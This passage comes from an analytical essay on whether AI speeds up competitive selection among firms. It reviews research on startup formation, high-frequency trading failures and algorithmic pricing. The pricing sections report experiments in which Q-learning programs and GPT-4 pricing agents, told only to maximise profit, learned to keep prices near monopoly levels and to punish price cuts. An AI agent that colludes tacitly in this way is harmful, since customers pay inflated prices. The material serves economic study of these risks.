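Even that smaller number is a projection. When the Census Bureau published *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), it had actual data on new employers only up to the end of 2023. For later applications, it used a statistical model to estimate how likely each one was to lead to a payroll. If AI now lets founders manage without staff, a model based on earlier applicants could project too many employers.

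The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts workplaces that really do have employees. Adding up its quarterly rates gives the following yearly picture:

| Period | Establishment births | Establishment deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| 2021 | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| 2022 | 15.7% | 13.0% |
| 2023 | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| 2024 | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| Latest four quarters | 13.8% | 12.9% |

Births peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and have since fallen. Turnover among US employers is higher than before the pandemic, but it hasn't risen since ChatGPT's release. The end of the pandemic boom could be hiding an effect of AI, so several researchers have compared industries or places that differ in how much they can use AI.

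*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) compares business applications in 19 US sectors, using an index of how closely AI's abilities match the work people do in each. Between October 2022 and March 2026, monthly applications rose by 46% in professional services, where exposure to AI is high, and by 7% in construction, where it is low. On average, growth was 15 percentage points higher for each additional point on the index, which runs from about −2 to 2. There are big exceptions, though. Applications in finance, which has the highest exposure, grew by only 7%.

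The gap between exposed and unexposed sectors appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, then returned in the spring of 2024 and has widened since. Gallacher notes that its return coincided with the arrival of AI systems that can carry out multi-step tasks. But a single estimate for the whole period after ChatGPT's release is not statistically significant.

Remote work is the most serious confounder. Across the 19 sectors, exposure to AI correlates at 0.91 with the share of jobs that people can do from home. When Gallacher included both in a comparison of 82 narrower industries, remote work remained a significant predictor of growth in applications, but AI exposure did not. Gallacher argues that the ability to work remotely is almost a by-product of exposure to AI, so controlling for it would remove part of the real effect. That may be right, but the overlap leaves no good way to distinguish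 a boom caused by AI from a lasting boom in businesses that people run from home.

Total applications in the 19 sectors rose by about 14% over the period, but applications that gave a date for paying the first wages fell. They fell less in more exposed sectors, though Gallacher's fitted line implies a decline of about 5% even in the most exposed one. Much of the growth may therefore consist of people working for themselves.

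Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found a larger effect in *Prompted to Start*. They measured each industry's exposure by the tasks people used Anthropic's Claude for in December 2024, then compared industries above and below the median exposure, before and after generative AI became widely available. In a commercial directory of US businesses covering 2020 to 2024, the number of new firms rose over 20% more in the more exposed industries. In the Census Bureau's data on business applications, the difference was only 3.8%, or 5.5% for corporations.

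The two figures cover different periods and use different industry classifications, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone who quotes the 20% should also know about the 3.8%. Both figures also compare exposed industries with others. If AI drew founders from construction into software, exposed industries would show a relative gain even if the total number of new firms stayed the same.

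Bena and colleagues also measured exposure two years after ChatGPT's release, so an industry might score high because AI startups had already entered it. Their ranking of industries correlates at 0.7 to 0.8 with indices that other researchers built by different methods, which partly addresses this problem. They also found no sign that applications in exposed industries were growing faster than in other industries before late 2022, but their "before" period is 2020 to 2022, an unusual time to start a business.

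Entry increased only among firms that started below the usual size for their industry, and startups in the more exposed categories began with about a quarter fewer employees. Employment at firms less than two years old still rose 7.4% more in exposed industries, because there were more of these firms. Employment at older firms did not change significantly, so there was no sign yet that new firms were displacing them.

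Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied China at a much finer geographic scale. They divided the country into 166,156 cells of about five square kilometres and mapped over 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024 to these cells. They compared cells where somebody had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in the country.

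China dropped its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The comparison within cities removes any recovery that a whole city shared, but office districts may have recovered differently from residential ones. When Cai and colleagues instead chose the cells using patents unrelated to AI, the effect largely vanished, which would be surprising if innovative business districts had simply recovered faster.

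Their finding about firm size is less certain. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, while the number of new large firms fell, but "small" here means registered capital below one million yuan. Since July 2024, Chinese company law has required shareholders of most new companies to pay in their registered capital within five years, which gives them a reason to register less.

*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, scored industries by how much AI tools can help with the early work of starting a business. After ChatGPT's release, firm formation rose by over 10% in the industries where AI could help more. The increase was concentrated where founders need to experiment a lot before they know whether an idea works.

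Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has increased entry, mostly by small firms, where AI is most useful. The size of the effect is much less certain, and none of the studies shows that entry has risen across the whole economy.

### Exits and lifespans

There is little evidence on how AI has affected firm exit. The US establishment death rate jumped in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and has stayed at about 13% a year since. Part of the rise was a delayed effect of the pandemic boom in new establishments. Employers opened about 360,000 more establishments in 2021 than in 2019. If a fifth of those additional establishments closed within a year, they would account for over 70,000 of the 235,000 additional deaths in 2022 compared with 2019.

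Henrys, in *Businesses closing at slowest rate since 2016 despite economic gloom*, reports official figures showing that 9.8% of active businesses in Britain closed in 2024, down from 10.8% the year before. Neither country's totals can isolate the effect of AI, but they don't support the idea that AI is already raising the rate at which firms close.

Better data will take time. The Business Dynamics Statistics that the Census Bureau released in September 2025 end with 2023. They compare one March with the next, so their last year of firm deaths includes only about four months after ChatGPT's release. Lifespans will take even longer to measure, because about half of new businesses last five years and the oldest firms founded after ChatGPT's release have only just turned four.

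The one direct finding on survival is evidence against the claim. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* finds that firms founded after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI helps were more likely to survive and grew faster. The dissertation's explanation is that cheaper experiments mostly benefit able entrepreneurs. But lower costs could also raise survival even if founders were equally able, since a founder with no payroll can survive a bad year that would close a firm with ten employees. In that case, AI would add firms while making exit less selective.

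AI could also cause closures that have little to do with how well a firm is run. Bena and colleagues examined startups whose products depend on generative AI and classed 44% as highly reliant on other companies' models and another 51% as making meaningful use of them. If a major supplier raised its prices sharply or withdrew a model, many of these firms might close within months of each other. Turnover would jump, but honest and dishonest firms that relied on that supplier would face much the same risk, as in the third row of the two-type example.

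## High-frequency trading

Trading is the clearest test of premise 2, that faster decisions mean faster selection, because few other businesses have shortened their decision cycles so much. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions. Around 2010, traders were competing over milliseconds, and by 2021 they were competing over microseconds (millionths of a second) and even nanoseconds.

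Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell each share. A market maker posts offers on both sides, perhaps to buy at £10.00 and sell at £10.01, and earns a penny for each share it both buys and sells. News can make these offers stale. If the share is suddenly worth £10.05, whoever buys at £10.01 before the market maker cancels makes 4p at its expense. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so a trader who is a microsecond late may get nothing. These contests are called latency races, where latency is the delay between a signal and a response. High-frequency traders, firms that trade their own money with very fast programs, take part both as market makers and as snipers, who trade against other firms' stale offers.

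### Capital as a population

A trading strategy can spread without any firm opening or closing, because its market share is the share of money invested using it. In *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, Farmer showed that when traders reinvest their profits, capital moves between strategies according to the generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations that compete with, feed on or help one another. Farmer estimated that a market would take years to decades to become efficient, roughly the point at which no strategy can reliably beat the others.

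*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates such a market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from its dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Noise traders represent non-professionals, who trade mostly for reasons unrelated to value. Each strategy's wealth grows or shrinks daily with its returns.

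When Scholl and colleagues held wealth fixed and measured returns, value investors and trend followers earned less the more money they had. Trend followers profit from a slight tendency for price changes to continue into the next day, and their own trading removes that tendency. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a type's advantage depends on how common it is.

All three strategies earned about 2% a year when noise traders held roughly 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Near that point, an extra percentage point of the market's wealth lowered trend followers' own return by about 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for value investors and 0.01 for noise traders. A strategy that grew beyond its share would therefore earn less than the others and tend to shrink back.

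This kind of selection can cap a strategy's share. Suppose a new strategy has an s of 0.05 per round of reinvestment while it is very rare, and its advantage falls linearly to zero at a share of 20%. Growing from 1% to 10% then takes about 62 rounds, compared with 48 if s stayed constant. Growing from 10% to 19% takes another 70 rounds instead of 15, and the strategy never reaches 20%, however short the rounds are. A misaligned strategy can dominate a market only if it keeps its advantage when most of its rivals use it too.

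The simulated market was extremely slow even to approach a balance. Scholl and colleagues chose parameters that gave realistic levels of risk and return, and simulated 200 years of trading in each run. At the end, the distribution of wealth was often still more than 20% away from the balance point, because luck dominated the returns. When they varied the reinvestment rate thirtyfold, the market settled at roughly the same pace, because faster reinvestment moves more money into lucky strategies as well as good ones. Changing the amount of noise affected the pace substantially.

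It can take a long time to show that one trading strategy is better than another. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return divided by its variability. Holding the main US share index has an annual ratio of about 0.5. If another strategy's ratio is higher by D, it takes about (2/D)² years to show this with two standard deviations of confidence. For a strategy with a ratio 20% higher than the index's, D is 0.1, so this would take about 400 years.

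High-frequency trading shortens this wait because luck averages out over many small trades. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, studied 16 such firms trading 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. The median firm had a Sharpe ratio of 1.61, and a firm at the 90th percentile had 11.1. By the same formula, about 11 trading days would be enough to tell these two apart, though the formula ignores rare disasters, which may not show up in a few weeks of results. Faster decisions could therefore speed up selection by revealing within weeks instead of centuries which firms are better, but only if the worse firms then shrink, leave or get replaced.

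### Who wins the races

Latency races used to be hard to study because ordinary market data record only the winners. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days in 2015.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Random timing would have produced at most about four a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in shares worldwide are worth around $5 billion a year.

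Six firms won 82% of the races and also had most of the losses. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange let the later message win. The outcome of a single race among these firms is therefore partly luck, but this kind of luck soon averages out over the roughly 54,000 races a day in FTSE 100 shares.

Four of the six were mainly snipers. They made 57% of the successful trades against stale offers but had posted only 11% of the offers that got taken. Firms outside the top six had posted 58%. This looks like the predator–prey relationship in Farmer's model, and it presumably limits the snipers too, since they would have less to take if slower firms stopped posting offers.

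The opportunity in trend following shrinks as more firms do it. An advantage in speed also disappears when many firms buy a faster connection, but only until somebody buys an even faster one. Baron and colleagues found that a firm's speed rank explained its revenue better than its reaction time in microseconds did. They also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections for traders' computers housed next to its own. The three firms that rose in the speed ranking gained revenue relative to the four that fell. Seven firms are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that being faster than competitors causes higher revenue.

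The pressure to be fast persists even after every serious competitor has become fast. In the Swedish data, trading volume per firm rose and revenue per krona traded fell, so revenue per firm stayed roughly the same.

### Faster decisions, much the same leaders

Between 2010 and 2014, the reaction time of the fastest trading firm in Sweden fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. If premise 2 were right, the leading firms should have lost their places more often as reaction times fell, but Baron and colleagues found little sign of this. Revenue stayed about as concentrated, and trading volume became only slightly less concentrated. Firms that did well one month also tended to do well the next, with a correlation of roughly 0.6 for revenue.

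In its first month of trading a share, a firm typically was slower than established firms and earned about 1,900 kronor a day less from that share than they did. Each day, it was also 1.4 percentage points more likely than they were to stop trading the share. Over a month of 21 trading days, that difference alone would make about a quarter of newcomers leave.

Turnover was high, but much of it was among newcomers. Slower firms with lower revenue tended to leave. This kind of selection removes challengers before they grow, so the population of successful firms changes little.

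The data cover only five years, starting when trading was already fast, so they can't show how turnover compared with the era of human traders. Concentration could also have stayed stable while one dominant firm replaced another, although the persistence of revenue makes frequent changes unlikely. And a firm that stopped trading one company's shares may still have been in business.

Firms may also be the wrong population to count. A trading firm can replace its programs every week and stay at the top of the ranking, and selection among those programs may be very fast. People outside the firms can't easily measure this selection. Scholl and colleagues point out that even a basic study of market ecology needs data on who traded with whom, which most researchers can't get.

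### AI trading agents

The programs in latency races mostly follow fixed rules that people wrote or tuned. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, distinguish these from agentic systems, which set intermediate goals, remember past events and revise their own strategies. One design they describe gives a language model a risk tolerance and several layers of memory, which retain annual reports longer than daily news. In another, separate agents handle facts and market mood, and a further agent reviews the results and adjusts the weight each gets in the next trade.

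A trading system that learns can change its behaviour after every trade, without any turnover. Language models, however, are far too slow to win a race by ten microseconds, so they are more likely to trade over longer periods or to write and test the fast programs. Using them to write and test programs could shorten the generation time of strategies inside a firm, but there don't seem to be any field data yet on how long strategies last before and after firms adopt them for this.

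The survey also describes a common training target for trading agents, which is return divided by recent volatility. An agent trained this way learns to trade less when prices become erratic. This is sensible for one owner, but if many agents learn to do it, they may all withdraw at once, when other traders most need someone to trade with.

### Below human reaction time

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, argued that very fast markets behave in a fundamentally different way. They found 18,520 events between 2006 and 2011, about twelve per trading day, in which a US share price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. The sizes of events that lasted over a second followed a power law, as is common in slower markets, but the pattern broke down when they included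 shorter events. For crashes, it began to break down at around 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster takes to notice a checkmate.

They attribute the abrupt price moves to crowding. In their model, traders watch the last m price moves and pick from 2^(m+1) possible strategies. If m is 10, there are 2,048 strategies, and a thousand traders rarely pick the same one. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, with an average of over 60 traders on each, and a group sharing a strategy can move the price abruptly.

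A later paper, *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018), found that in at least 60% of the events studied, most of the price change came from a single market order, an order to trade immediately at the best price available. This points to a simpler cause, because one large order can produce such a change without any feedback between machines.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) extended the analysis to 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 2021 in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened before an event began, and the largest price jumps happened on little trading volume. Many events came just after the market opened or closed, when there are few offers in the order book. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages of offers cause many of the events, and that either people or machines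 can create these shortages by cancelling orders. They lacked full order-book data and don't exclude other mechanisms. Fast programs that all cancel at once might still cause some of the shortages.

Neither explanation requires selection. In the crowding model, each trader holds a fixed set of strategies and uses whichever has worked best recently. The model never removes or copies traders, and no new strategies appear. An "ecology" here means a set of interacting strategies, and many small crashes don't show that the set is evolving.

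### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

The two best-known failures of automated trading lasted minutes. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to a thin market in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

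| Eastern time | What happened on 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of the contracts, start selling; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
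| 2:45:28 | An automatic control at the exchange stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds go through at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 |

The selling program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders raised the volume by passing contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, including some at a penny a share.

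The strategies involved were all in place before the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun analysed E-mini trades from that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The crash came from how ordinary strategies interacted when an unusual order arrived in a thin market, not from a shift in the mix towards a harmful strategy. Such failures can be hard to trace to a single cause. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, the official report on a similar disruption in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 found no single cause.

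Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, failed because of an internal software error. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new code on seven servers in late July 2012 but missed an eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the error. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Customers' orders then activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares, so it kept sending orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then also began sending orders without stopping.

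Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and in 2013 it merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm. The SEC fined Knight $12 million that October for inadequate controls.

Power Peg spread from one server to eight because staff reactivated it on the other seven by mistake, not because of its results, so this wasn't selection. The case also shows how a harmful trait can survive selection. Power Peg had no effect on Knight's profits for nine years, so competition couldn't remove it, and the firm suffered in the market only after the damage was done.

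Another strategy used on the day of the Flash Crash is closer to what selection might favour. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, used a program that misled other traders about demand by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept. This practice, called spoofing, made him money at other people's expense, so rivals had a reason to copy it. US prosecutors charged Sarao in 2015, almost five years after the crash. The exchange's automatic control had reacted to the falling price within seconds, but it couldn't identify who was spoofing.

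### Trading halts and batch auctions

After the crash, US regulators relied mainly on trading halts. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. These pauses didn't apply in the first 15 minutes of the day, which covered a third of Knight's 45 minutes. They were also triggered by price moves, whereas much of Knight's problem was the number of orders.

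Since 2013, exchanges have instead rejected trades outside a moving band around each share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole market if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, and close it for the rest of the day if the index falls 20%.

Halts work because they are automatic and nobody has to diagnose the problem first. A five-second pause is very long for a program that reacts in microseconds, and it gives other traders time to post new offers. But on 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, which made it hard to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading. Halts limit the damage from a sudden failure but barely affect which strategies survive, because the same strategies return with the same capital when trading resumes.

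Batch auctions would make traders compete mainly on price rather than speed. The exchange would collect all orders that arrive within a short interval, treat them as simultaneous and match them at a single price. Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second and one trader is 10 microseconds faster than another. The faster trader would benefit from the lead only when an interval ends between the arrival of the two orders, which would happen about once in 10,000 times.

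Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. They also note that the firms now winning the races have good reason to oppose the change. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) adds that auctions may make prices adjust to news less continuously.

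Inverso and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents, which may learn whatever an exchange's rules make profitable, including racing, strategic delay and withdrawing offers when others need them. Their position paper reports no experiments, but the latency races support part of the argument. The rule that the first message wins has rewarded investment in speed for years, without any trader needing to value speed for its own sake. If an exchange replaced that rule, a small lead in speed would lose most of its value for both people and AI agents, without anyone having to learn their goals.

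## Pricing algorithms

Trading firms keep their programs secret, so outsiders can't easily see one replace another. Pricing algorithms, which are programs that set a seller's prices, are easier to study. Researchers can build simple ones and have them compete in a simulated market, and real sellers have to show their prices to customers. Such studies have found that pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without being programmed to.

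Pricing agents in the phone-case market could come to charge higher prices in three ways. An agent may raise its prices gradually as it finds out which prices earn more, which is learning. The seller may try several agents and keep the one that earns the most, which is selection inside one firm. Or a software vendor may sell one successful program to many sellers, which is selection across the market if sellers buy the program because of its results. Most of the research is about learning. Learning doesn't require turnover, so evidence of learning can't show that AI speeds up selection, even if prices rise a lot.

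### Learning to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates. The rows are the situations it can face, here the two sellers' prices in the previous round, and the columns are the prices it can charge now. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

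new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × highest estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets the weight of new results, and δ sets how much later profits count. In round t, the program picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise charges the price with the highest estimate. So it starts out choosing entirely at random and gradually stops experimenting.

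In the main experiment, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. If each seller charged its best price for a single round, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β. On average, the programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would make over the competitive level.

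High prices could just mean that the programs had failed to find better ones. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price to about 1.54. Prices typically returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in over 95% of cases. Economists usually call it collusion when sellers punish a price cut and then return to high prices, even if they never communicate.

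The punishment also explains why the programs need memory and must give some weight to future profits. When that weight, δ, was 0.35 instead of 0.95, the programs gained only 16% of the extra profit. Programs that couldn't react to past prices also gained little.

This kind of learning somewhat resembles selection, because the program charges a price more often if that price has earned more. For some simpler programs without memory, the equations are close to those for natural selection with mutation. But the competing "population" is the set of prices that one program might charge. The program itself isn't replaced, and nothing spreads from one seller to another.

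### From rounds to years

Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took about 400,000 rounds with little experimentation and several million with a lot. In the middle of the range they tested, it took 850,000 on average. How long that is in practice depends on how often the sellers reprice:

| Time between price changes | 85,000 rounds | 400,000 rounds | 850,000 rounds |
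|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 230 years | 1,100 years | 2,300 years |
| One hour | 9.7 years | 46 years | 97 years |
| One minute | 59 days | 9 months | 19 months |
| One second | 1 day | 4.6 days | 9.8 days |

The shorter times apply only to sellers with enough customers for every round to bring new evidence, as it did in the simulation.

Much of the delay comes from how slowly the programs stop experimenting. With β at 0.00001, the middle of the range, a program still picks 37% of its prices at random after 100,000 rounds, and takes about 460,000 rounds to get down to 1%. A rival can't settle on a response while those prices are still partly random. Profits start to rise well before learning is complete, so higher prices reach customers sooner than the table suggests.

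A firm could also train its program in a simulation, where a session takes a few seconds of computing. But when Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time. The 85,000-round column gives a rough idea of how long this retraining might take.

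Turnover can therefore disrupt this kind of collusion. In another test, a competitor entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting often became profitable. If the phone-case seller and its rivals replace their agents every week and reprice every minute, each agent plays 10,080 rounds. Q-learning agents that needed 85,000 rounds to adjust to new opponents would be replaced before they finished, even if they had inherited a fully trained table.

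### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Many of them adopted a product from a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024).

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. For each station, they looked for the week with the clearest break in each of three measures: the number of daily price changes, their average size, and how quickly the station responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, mostly in mid-2017.

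Stations with better managers might both adopt software and earn more, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. The idea is that a brand's headquarters may help its stations buy the software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one of them.

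After stations adopted the software, margins rose by about 9% on average, but stations with no competitor in their postcode had no statistically significant increase. In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, if both adopted it, and didn't change if only one did. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped the monopolists too, so the difference suggests that it weakened competition.

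Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise a later version that used four signs of adoption, including responses to oil prices and local weather. It classed only about 20% of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by about 15% on average. The final paper, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, still finds that margins rise only at stations with competitors, and in markets of two or three stations only if all adopt. The estimate of who adopted evidently depends on the method, but the contrast between markets remained when the method changed.

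In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Assad and colleagues suggest that the algorithms learned over that year that undercutting rivals isn't profitable. If so, adopting the software was a form of turnover, but most of the rise in margins came from learning afterwards.

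The programs can't have learned by the slow method in Calvano's experiment, though, because a station that changed its price ten times a day would get through only 3,650 rounds in a year. The programs may have used a faster method or started with a lot of historical data. The vendor may also have updated the software during the year, or managers may have taken that long to trust it. We can't tell from prices alone which explanation is right, or whether neighbouring stations used the same program.

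If pricing software raises margins only when the rival uses it too, as the results for stations with one rival suggest, the first adopters gain little. Suppose the software gives users a selection strength of 0.05 per generation when their only rival also uses it, and no advantage otherwise. If 1% of sellers have it and they are scattered at random, only one user in a hundred has such a rival. The software then needs about 2,050 generations to reach half the market, compared with 92 if every user had the full advantage. If 20% of sellers have it at the start, it needs about 88 generations, even though the advantage still depends on the rival.

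A large brand or vendor can skip most of this slow early stage by supplying many sellers at once. Two brands, Aral and Shell, run more than a quarter of Germany's petrol stations. Concern about a common supplier also motivated the American lawsuits against RealPage, whose software many landlords use to set rents.

### High prices without collusion

Fast pricing can also raise prices without punishment or learning. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large online retailers, each of which changed prices at its own regular intervals. They found that some retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals.

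Suppose one seller sets its price once a week, while the other reprices every hour and always charges 0.05 less. The slow seller gains few customers by cutting its price, because the fast seller will be cheaper again within the hour. With the same demand formula and costs as in Calvano's experiment, the slow seller's most profitable price is about 1.94, so the fast seller charges 1.89. Both prices are far above the competitive price of 1.47, even though the slow seller isn't cooperating with anyone.

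This example assumes a fixed rule. In Brown and MacKay's model, firms choose their own rules, and simple algorithms can still raise prices in equilibrium, where no firm could do better by changing its own rule. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) treats this as a separate harm from collusion.

In the example, the fast seller earns about 16% more than the slow one, so sellers have a reason to buy faster software, as traders pay for faster connections. But prices rise as soon as one seller becomes faster. A shorter decision cycle can therefore harm customers even if turnover stays the same.

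### Language-model agents

Q-learning programs learn slowly, which was a good reason to doubt that they would collude in practice. Language models don't have to learn pricing from scratch, because they have already trained on large amounts of text. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists this among the features that make them plausible pricing agents, along with the ability to follow plain instructions in many markets. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

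Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into nearly the same market as Calvano's. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or telling it that its competitor was a program.

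Prices were well above the competitive level by the end of 300 rounds. With daily repricing, 300 rounds would take less than ten months, while the 850,000 rounds in Calvano's experiment would take about 2,300 years. The two experiments measure different things, since Calvano's programs had to settle on a stable strategy, but the gap is still very large. Fish and colleagues got similar results in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

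They also compared two versions of the instructions. One, which I'll call the profit prompt, repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermined profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and said that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but pairs of agents given the profit prompt charged more and earned close to what a monopolist would.

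To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation, since few of the agents' original notes mentioned them.

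Because a few lines of text made such a difference, anyone who copies the instructions also copies much of the pricing behaviour. This trait therefore has high heredity, which matters for selection. Sellers can also share instructions easily. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, already includes some for pricing.

Other experiments have found different forms of coordination. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the products among themselves. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents colluded by communicating with each other.

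In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two agents with the same instructions compete in several markets. Another language model then read the full records, including the agents' reasoning, and rewrote the instructions for both to improve them. It wasn't allowed to use the instructions to pass secret signals.

After three rounds of rewriting, total profit had barely changed, but prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to its share of what a monopolist would earn. The new instructions advised agents to keep a stable price difference and avoid charging exactly the same price. They also worked in markets that the rewriting model hadn't seen. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, because the improvement in each agent's profit has a p-value of 0.03 and Tian compared more than one measure over several rounds.

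This isn't selection either, because there was only one set of instructions at a time. It resembles a vendor updating its program for all its customers at once. Both sellers always received the same version, so instructions to undercut the other seller could never outperform a different version.

### Choosing the algorithm instead of the price

In practice, sellers can choose different software. Economists can treat this choice as an algorithm-selection game, in which each seller picks an algorithm, the algorithms set prices and the sellers receive the profits. Calvano and colleagues suggest studying such a game, with firms choosing α and β. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a similar game in which people choose their agents' preferences before the agents bargain, and they warn that it could become a race to the bottom.

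Fish and colleagues also set an agent with the profit prompt against one with the undercutting prompt. The agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than its rival. It also charged less than it would have against another agent with the profit prompt.

That may look like proof that selection favours undercutting, but a seller deciding whether to switch also needs to know what it would earn by keeping its present algorithm. An example with invented prices and the same demand formula shows why. The "high" algorithm charges 1.80 against its own kind, and the "low" algorithm always charges 1.60. Profits are per 100 potential customers:

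| Pairing | Profit of high algorithm | Profit of low algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 32.7 each | |
| Both low | | 27.2 each |
| High stays at 1.80 against low | 21.8 | 36.3 |
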